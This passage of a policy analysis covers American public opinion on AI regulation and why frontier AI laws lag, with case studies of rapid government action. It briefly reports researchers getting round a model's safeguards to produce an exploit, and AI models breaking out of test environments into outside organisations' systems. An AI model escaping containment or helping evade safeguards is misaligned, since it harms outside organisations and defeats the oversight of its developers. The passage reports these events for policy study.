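In the October poll, 57% of voters also thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Majorities in both parties want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats answered "too little". Disagreement between the parties' voters is therefore a poor explanation for Congress's failure to pass a law.

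These questions didn't mention specific drawbacks of regulation. Fox News asked voters whether rules should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation, and 80% chose protecting the public. Few people would choose innovation without being told what they might lose through regulation. A pollster who asked about delaying a new medical tool by a year might get a different answer, since 57% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to be good for medical research.

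Many of the opinions are also vague. Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, which is what the fight over pre-emption is about. A third (33%) weren't sure, while 52% chose the federal government and only 15% chose the states, although only states have passed frontier laws. In Fox News's poll, 54% gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for the issue, and 51% gave the federal government that much. A politician could claim public support for a strict licensing law, a voluntary code or a ban on state laws.

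Still, the general preference for more regulation is too consistent to be explained by question wording, and it is not new. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found in August 2025 that 68% of 4,446 adults wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety.

### How few people vote on it

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, so people mention AI only if it comes to mind. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology, according to its *Most Important Problem*. By comparison, 30% named government and poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

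The 1% is an imperfect measure of concern about AI because it includes people worried about other technology and excludes people who fear losing a job to AI but answered "unemployment". The second group can't be large, because only 1% named unemployment or jobs.

Election polls also found that AI mattered less to voters than other issues. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found that AI drove 1% of votes in November's midterms, the lowest share of any option. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,917 registered voters a month before the election, found that the economy was very important to 84% of them, the future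 of democracy to 73% and healthcare to 68%. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) had the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top.

Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of these staff, 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% put inflation there. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers about AI.

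To see how little 1% can do, suppose that a million people vote in a race where one candidate wants to regulate AI and the other doesn't. Of these voters, 10,000 decide on AI alone, and they split 65 to 35 in favour of regulation. The candidate who wants regulation gains 6,500 votes and the other 3,500. The net effect is 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race. The effect grows with the number of voters who decide on AI and with how one-sided they are:

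| Share of voters who decide on AI | Net effect if they split 65–35 | Net effect if they split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| 10% | 3 points | 8 points |

This calculation assumes that supporters and opponents of regulation are equally likely to vote on the issue. If 1% of the 650,000 supporters chose a candidate based on AI regulation, but 3% of the other 350,000 voters did, a candidate who favored regulation would gain 6,500 votes and lose 10,500. The candidate would then lose a close race by taking a position that 65% of voters share. American gun laws are the usual example of a committed minority defeating a less committed majority. Opponents of AI regulation don't seem to have such a bloc of voters, and have relied on campaign money instead.

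An issue can lose politicians votes even when few people name it as the country's biggest problem in Gallup's open question. Abortion also got 1% in September 2026, and guns got less than half a percent. Yet Gallup found in 2024 that 32% of voters would back only candidates who shared their view on abortion.

The parties haven't taken clear and opposite sides on AI, as they have on abortion. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A voter who cares about AI safety therefore can't just choose a party, and has to find out what individual candidates think. Sometimes the candidates don't differ much either. In Alex Bores's New York primary, the candidate who beat him held similar views on AI.

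### What people know about AI

Most people already know about AI, so unawareness can't explain the issue's low salience. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 79% had used it in the past month. Pew found in February that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*.

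Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people want stricter rules. In the Annenberg survey, 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But the heavy users were somewhat less likely to say that government had done too little (63% compared with 71%), perhaps because they like a product they use every day.

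There is little good polling on whether people know the term "artificial general intelligence". Pollsters more often describe the idea, as Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier had mostly expected them to take decades longer.

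Well before ChatGPT, ordinary Americans already expected very powerful AI soon, yet hardly any political pressure followed. One possible reason is that people made these forecasts casually. Someone who really believed that machines would do most jobs better than people within ten years would probably want to know what the government planned to do about it. Another survey, by the Sentience Institute, a research group, found in 2023 that one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. This suggests that many people have only a loose idea of what current systems are, so their predictions of when more powerful ones will arrive may not mean much.

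People say they fear losing control of AI when asked. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

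Survey results change when people have to compare AI with other dangers. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several causes was most likely to lead to human extinction. About 4% chose AI, and 42% chose nuclear war. The figures would probably be different after three more years of AI progress, but they matter less than the difference between asking people whether AI concerns them, which makes it easy to say yes, and asking them to compare it with other dangers. Voting also requires a comparison, because people have to cover everything they care about with one choice.

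Information about AI's risks can raise concern, at least for a while. For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines were about AI causing a catastrophe, and others were about its present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, and no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But every group remained more worried about the present harms than about catastrophe.

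This result is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out everyday problems. It is weaker evidence that an information campaign would change elections, because the experiment measured concern immediately after reading, and people who become slightly more worried about AI may still be much more worried about rent.

### Why jobs and data centres feel closer

In the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign competition (74%) or illegal immigration (60%). Fewer voters (62%) worried about losing control of AI. People know what losing a job is like and can imagine how it would happen. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway near him. Loss of control is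 harder to picture because it involves software the public can't see, and the worst version has never happened.

Even when people fear that AI will hurt jobs, they are often worried about other people's jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. In the summer, 58% expected AI to be bad for employment over the next ten years, and even more expected harm to privacy (69%) and children's safety online (61%). Annenberg asked about 13 areas, but none covered loss of control or weapons, so it is unknown how these would have ranked.

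Data centres are the only part of the AI industry that has clearly influenced votes. In November 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments.

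This happened in the same election in which AI drove 1% of votes. The two results are compatible because a ballot measure covers a single issue, so voters don't have to weigh it against others. Someone who cares mostly about inflation can vote on inflation in the congressional race and still vote against the data centre on the same ballot.

By Olson's logic, people have little incentive to campaign for a frontier safety law, but opponents of a data centre find it easier to organise. The noise, water use and pressure on electricity bills fall on people who live near each other. They know which officials will decide on the site, and they can fill a meeting room. The customers who would benefit from the extra computing power are spread around the world, and most don't know the site exists.

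The forty-one contests are not a fair sample of the country, since measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry, but national polls are consistent with their results. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked officials who supported local data centres, and only 8% liked them for it. Republicans disliked such officials less often than Democrats did, but three times as many Republicans disliked them as liked them.

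Some of this opposition is about AI itself. Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some participants feared more surveillance. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angrier about losing control over a world that was changing too fast than about any particular harm.

But a vote against a data centre does little for AI safety. If one county refuses, the developer can look for another, and the model trained there will be available in both. Restrictions across much of the country might slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but they wouldn't require anybody to test a model. They may also let politicians respond to public anger about AI without regulating the models. In the October poll, 56% of voters supported limits on building data centres, and politicians can explain such limits much more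 easily than a compute threshold.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) why companies do best when the public isn't watching. He studied how several European countries and Japan wrote rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed this technical subject, so politicians had little to gain by learning it. They relied on managers' expertise, let them sit on the committees that drafted the rules, and mostly gave them what they wanted. Journalists also depended on managers for explanations and seldom challenged them.

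Culpepper compared this with executive pay, which angered voters. Managers had as much money and expertise as before, but these gave them less influence once politicians could win or lose votes on the issue. He called the first kind of politics quiet and the second noisy.

Frontier AI laws fit the description of quiet politics well. A legislator can explain in a sentence why a data centre will raise electricity bills, but needs much longer to explain why a threshold should be 10²⁵ rather than 10²⁶ operations, or why "reasonable care" is weaker than "reasonable assurance". Few voters probably noticed when California's legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in SB 1047, or when New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten after it passed.

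Noisy politics would reduce the companies' advantage, but wouldn't by itself produce good rules. Angry voters can force a legislature to act even if they don't know which tests are worth requiring. The data-centre votes, an example of noisy politics, led to restrictions on the most visible part of the industry rather than the most dangerous part.

Politicians may also respond to opinions that voters don't yet act on. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that members of Congress worry about what inattentive voters might think later, especially if an opponent can trace a bad result to a particular vote. A governor who vetoes an AI bill takes a similar risk, because challengers could cite the veto if a model later helped someone cause a disaster. This may help explain why Newsom, after vetoing SB 1047, asked for expert advice and signed a milder bill instead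 of dropping the subject. This motive would be hard to prove, since a politician who acts on it is unlikely to say so.

### Does low salience cause the delay?

Legislators passed the existing frontier AI laws without pressure from voters. Illinois enacted the strictest state law in July 2026, when fewer than half a percent of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. The legislature needed sponsors who cared about the subject and colleagues with no strong reason to object. Low public attention can even help a bill, because opponents can't stir up voters against it either.

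Strong public concern about an issue doesn't guarantee a law. In February 2024, Gallup found that 28% of Americans named immigration as the country's most important problem, more than named any other issue. That month the Senate blocked a border bill that negotiators from both parties had spent months writing. Each party had voters who would punish it for the wrong kind of compromise. AI legislation has avoided this problem so far, but might face it if the parties took opposite sides.

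A better comparison is between different AI laws. By the end of 2025, more than 40 states had passed laws on deepfakes, but only California and New York had passed frontier AI laws. Deepfakes have recognisable victims, including schoolchildren and politicians themselves, and people understand the harm immediately, which supports the idea that familiarity speeds up legislation. But deepfake laws are also much easier to write, because legislators can define a fake sexual image of a real person fairly precisely, and nobody can yet do the same for an unsafe model. The comparison therefore can't show whether familiarity or ease of drafting explains the difference.

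Low salience seems to explain the laws' content better than their timing. California and New York both dropped the clause that could have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. To keep it, politicians would have had to fear some other group more than the companies, and voters weren't that group. If the lag is measured to the first binding limit on risk, rather than to the first law of any kind, low salience has probably lengthened it.

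### Evidence from other countries

Support for regulation is high in many countries. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

People in other countries don't rank AI first either. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) asked people in 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem. The most common answers were the economy, work, governance and safety. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), so the results predate this year's alarm about AI.

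The EU nevertheless passed the most demanding law on frontier AI of any democracy. Parliament approved the AI Act a few months before the June 2024 election, but in its survey after the election, voters most often cited prices and the economy as their reasons for voting. Members of the Parliament gained little electorally from the Act. They passed it because the Commission had proposed it, and in the EU system Commission proposals usually get a full hearing whether or not voters are interested. China's government, which faces no competitive elections, regulated generative AI sooner than the EU did.

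In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024, 72% of British adults said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto and won a large majority, but it has not yet passed such a law. Few voters seem to have chosen Labour because of that promise, so the government could delay the law with little political risk.

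These cases suggest that public pressure isn't necessary for regulation. Institutions that propose technical laws on their own initiative can regulate without it. Its absence matters more in Britain and the US Congress, where lawmakers have to choose between AI and the issues voters ask about.

### Whether the public's attention will last

Several polls suggest that Americans are growing more worried about AI. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% a month earlier and the highest share since polling on the question began in March. Reuters and Ipsos also found that opposition to the government using AI to choose military targets had risen from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026.

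Most of this is about people's opinions rather than how important the issue is to them. Gallup's figure for technology rose from under 0.5% in May, June and July to 1% in August and September, but it had also been 1% in April. In a poll of about 1,000 people, 1% is about ten respondents, so the increase could be chance. Annenberg's surveys don't show growing attention either. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer. The summer interviews ended on 19 July, however, before much of the news about AI agents breaking into other companies.

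Politicians may notice a change before it appears in such figures. Mamo noted that two governors running for re-election, the Republican Greg Abbott in Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. He read this as public pressure, though he hadn't seen their private polls. Buchanan's respondents were asked after the election which industries Democrats should crack down on, and they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, which politicians have attacked for decades.

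The economist Anthony Downs gave reasons to expect a rise in public attention to be temporary. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts worry about a problem but the public doesn't. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they demand a quick solution. In the third stage, they learn what a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored. Finally, another issue takes over the public's attention, and the original problem gets only occasional notice.

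Downs thought the cycle was most likely under three conditions: most people don't suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it also benefit many people, and the problem isn't exciting enough to stay in the news. Frontier AI meets the first condition so far, since few people have suffered serious harm from a frontier model. It also meets the second, because about half of American adults use chatbots. It may not meet the third, because new models appear every few weeks and some of them do alarming things, so journalists will probably continue to have new stories to report.

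American opinion in late 2026 looks most like the second stage. Large majorities want government action, and almost nobody has asked them to give anything up for it. The third stage would begin if a law delayed a product that people wanted, or if opponents persuaded them that caution would let China win. The argument about China may be harder to make than politicians assume. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

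The cycle also makes the speed of legislation more important. Downs observed that agencies and programmes created while the public is alarmed often survive after it loses interest. A bill still in committee by then doesn't have that advantage. If a legislature started in January 2027 with a text ready and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, it might finish while voters still cared. If it started from nothing and took as long as the EU did, it would write most of its rules after the public had lost interest.

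## What has made governments act quickly

Governments have occasionally dealt with AI in months, weeks or even days. Each time, something that usually slows AI law was missing. An older case, the American drug law of 1938, shows what it took for Congress to act quickly on a dangerous product.

| Case | Trigger | Legal power | Time taken | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | ChatGPT and Chinese rivals to it | Existing laws on data and online security | 8½ months from ChatGPT's release | A legislature to persuade |
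| US export controls on two models, June 2026 | A way round one model's safeguards | A 2018 law on exports | 3 days from the models' release | The need to write a general rule |
| EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Models broke into outside systems during tests | The AI Act | About 3 months from the first disclosure | The need to pass a law |
| US drug law, 1938 | Over 100 deaths from an untested medicine | A new statute | 8 months from the deaths | Doubt about the danger |

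### China's interim rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. The regulator didn't need a new statute, because it could rely on laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information that the legislature had passed between 2016 and 2021. It had also written rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and video, so it had a registration system it could extend to chatbots.

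Chinese officials also knew what they wanted to test. Under a technical standard of February 2024, companies must write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Western laws on frontier AI set no such pass mark. But the Chinese test mainly measures whether a chatbot produces content that the government forbids, which censors have decades of experience in judging, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking into banks' computer systems.

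Competition and industry pressure remained. The draft rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final rules require them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The final rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model used only inside the company.

China's regulator acted quickly because it already had the powers it needed. Authoritarian government also helped, since companies had no realistic way to fight the rules in court or at an election. But it does not fully explain the speed, because the same government has been slow to pass a general AI law. It put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025.

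### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It could help hospitals and banks repair their systems, or help criminals attack them. The White House drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to examine such models. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, President Trump pulled the draft hours before the signing ceremony in May over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks helped stop the order, and says he dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days.

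Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a model to trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which developers and the operators of essential services can share information about software flaws and repair them.

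Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government heard about it. On 12 June, before the order's testing process existed, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

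The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify a single company that it needs an export licence. It has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chip-making equipment to China. Congress largely exempted export controls from the public comment period and court review that slow ordinary regulation. The department could name two products, so it didn't have to define a dangerous model or choose a threshold. Lobbyists had almost no time to respond. Rivalry with China had helped to stop the 90-day review a few weeks earlier, but now it was a reason for control, because the aim was to keep a powerful tool from foreign intelligence services.

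The speed left little time to find out how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every model it tried could write the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small and cheap ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the withdrawal denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and it took a useful tool away from people defending their own systems.

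Anthropic's fix was a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than the old one did. The government may have had other reasons for its decision, but it didn't publish any.

### The break-ins and the European inquiries

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. In that respect, these incidents were more serious than the June episode, but the US government did not respond with anything as forceful as the June letter.

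One likely reason is that the June power, export controls, did not cover the break-ins. Export controls can stop a company from giving foreigners access to a product, but the break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, so Commerce had no sale or release to block. No federal statute required companies to contain the models they were testing. In September the industry made new promises in a White House accord. Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that the accord was only "morally binding", and she wants binding rules. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, also called the companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for compulsory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and a government plan for responding to the next one.

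The European Commission had a law that might apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient. It sent formal requests for information, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described in two speeches in October. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

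The timing was partly luck. The Commission's enforcement powers began only weeks after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If the same break-in had happened a year earlier, the Commission would have had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

Even with these powers, the Commission has been much slower than Commerce was. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Formal investigations might open that month or in January, at least five months after the first disclosure, and any fine would come later.

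The Commission also has to show that the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exempts both incidents. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators wrote that limit for planned trials, and a court might have to decide whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the model gets out. Passing the law in advance removed the longest stage of the delay, but legislators had not foreseen this kind of accident.

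### How disasters change the law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Such an event gives people who already wanted change a strong argument and makes it harder for their opponents to keep the subject quiet.

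The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill pushed Congress to legislate on oil-spill liability, which it had argued about since the mid-1970s. Part of the dispute was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and 17 months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a disaster alone is not enough to produce a law. Kingdon described three largely independent processes: officials come to see some conditions as problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and public moods change what politicians will support. A law becomes likely when all three come together, which usually lasts only a short time. During that time, someone with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem getting public attention.

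Officials in Franklin Roosevelt's administration drafted a stronger American drug law in 1933, but drug makers and others fought it, and it was stuck in Congress for years. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company had checked the flavour but not the safety, and the law didn't require safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

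The FDA had no power to remove a medicine for being dangerous. It could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol, and it contained none. The agency saved lives by enforcing a labelling rule, much as Commerce later used export law against an AI model. In 1938 Congress added to the pending bill a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June, about eight months after the deaths. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so the FDA could not block a drug just by doing nothing.

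The deaths made further delay riskier for politicians. Congress passed the law within eight months, but most of its text was already five years old. Testing the drug would also have been easy before the disaster, since feeding the solvent to a few animals would have shown that it was poisonous.

A disaster can make a government act quickly even when most of the harm happens abroad. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, but an FDA reviewer had kept it off the American market. The story reached the American public in July 1962. By October Congress had strengthened drug law again, using a bill originally aimed largely at high drug prices.

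### Why Congress had passed no law by December

The break-ins were a weak focusing event compared with these cases. Nobody is known to have died, and most people had never heard of the organisations that were victims. The public learned about the break-ins from developers' own statements rather than by seeing them happen. Losing control of software is also hard to picture, whereas people need no expert to explain a drowned seabird or a dead child.

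The proposals weren't ready either. Kornbluh lists several, most of them from the weeks after the November election:

| Sponsors | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Casar and Sanders | Ban recursive self-improvement |
| Lieu and Moran | Make the largest developers keep a working off switch |
| Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Require incident reports, and have government-assigned testers check models before release or wide internal use |
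| Kelly | Have expert agencies set hazard levels, with safeguards for each, within six months |

These ideas are partly compatible, but they need different agencies, tests and definitions. In 1937, by contrast, Congress had one main bill that people had argued about for years. Legislators in 2026 also disagreed about how far states could regulate AI. The Beyer and Jacobs bill would let states go further than the federal rules, while the draft "Great American AI Act" would freeze state laws on AI development. Congress had the same dispute over oil spills until a disaster ended it.

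The politics were also unfavourable. Kornbluh quotes Trump as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Members of Congress spent much of the autumn campaigning. After the election, Democratic leaders had reason to wait for the new Congress, in which they could choose the text. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

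Executive action may also have reduced the pressure on Congress. After the June withdrawal, a politician could say that the government was already dealing with dangerous models, although the government had no comparable response to the break-ins. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what Congress would have done if Commerce had not intervened.

The lack of a statute by December doesn't show that the incidents had no effect. Only five months had passed since July, and Congress took eight months to pass the drug law, even with a bill already written, and 17 months to pass the oil spill law. If the new Congress also does nothing in 2027, the response to the incidents will look much worse by comparison.

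### What speed costs

Ordinary lawmaking is slow partly because legislators publish a text, people object to it, and courts can later check whether officials followed it. The June order skipped most of these steps. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a secret letter issued without warning". The public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

The legal basis was also strained. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised in three published opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software over the internet is not an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but no copy of the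 model. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked that power.

The government could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because programmers can often work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the controls applied to every foreigner. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle whether it had the power to impose them, and it could impose similar ones again.

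Vague powers also affect companies that receive no order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The June order had ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but a company that has just seen a rival's models disappear is unlikely to treat a government request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

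The description seems fair, although two interventions in one month are a small sample and OpenAI might have agreed to a limited release anyway. In one way the arrangement is worse than licensing, because it lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that come with a normal licence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal website Lawfare, pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testing institute depends on developers' cooperation.

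When the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models, and a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. The administration's allies deny that this dispute influenced the export controls. They may be right, but without published reasons nobody outside the government can check. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials let one political party's national committee use a new model before an election and exclude the other's. It also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the June action may have been legitimate.

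Ramzanali and Lenhart call the longer-term problem "regulatory debt". They borrow the idea from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who compared hasty code to a loan. A company can reasonably ship a messy program now and tidy it later, but if it puts off the tidying, each new feature takes longer to build, until programmers spend all their time on repairs. Governments run up a similar debt when they regulate a new technology with laws written for something else. Officials then have to stretch the old laws further for each new problem, and companies can't predict what those laws will cover next.

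The comparison to debt is useful partly because taking on debt is sometimes the right choice. The FDA was right to seize the elixir on a technicality, and within a year Congress passed a drug safety law that made the technicality unnecessary. Commerce's use of export law would look much better if Congress followed it with a statute on when the government may withdraw a model.

### Designs for a shorter lag

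Such a statute could prepare for emergencies by giving an agency clear powers before it needs them. This kind of delegation let China's regulator act in four months and the Commission send its questions in October. Legislators don't have to pass a new bill each time the technology changes, but an agency can be slow too. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to write a standard.

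American courts have made delegation harder. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and Kornbluh notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds only limited scope left for federal rules on models with published weights. Congress would therefore have to state in some detail what the agency may do, which again risks definitions that go out of date.

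Kornbluh suggests deadlines with a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, giving the Environmental Protection Agency a series of dates for setting treatment standards and banning companies from burying untreated waste if the agency was late. After years of missing other deadlines, the agency largely met these because industry now wanted it to finish. A default could work badly for AI if it were so harsh that officials rushed out a poor rule to avoid it. Under Senator Kelly's six-month limit, experts would also have to set hazard levels before they have reliable tests for them.

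Letting an agency update a threshold would address a narrower problem, which is that a fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third of what it was the year before. After two years, a model as capable as one that originally took 10²⁶ operations would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵. It would fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶, but an agency could lower the threshold without a new law. The European Commission can already change its threshold this way unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. An agency might change the number to suit a company or a president, but this is easier to notice if it publishes the number and its reasons for changing it. The June order allows updates, but its tests and thresholds are classified, so outsiders can't see whether officials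 have kept them current or applied them fairly.

An expiry date can help a law pass faster, because opponents may accept a temporary rule that they would fight if it were permanent. It also forces legislators to revisit the law. But a deadlocked legislature can let a good law lapse. A 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired at the start of October 2025 despite broad support in both parties, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. Legislators also commonly renew laws repeatedly without examining them. China's rules on generative AI are called "interim" but have no expiry date.

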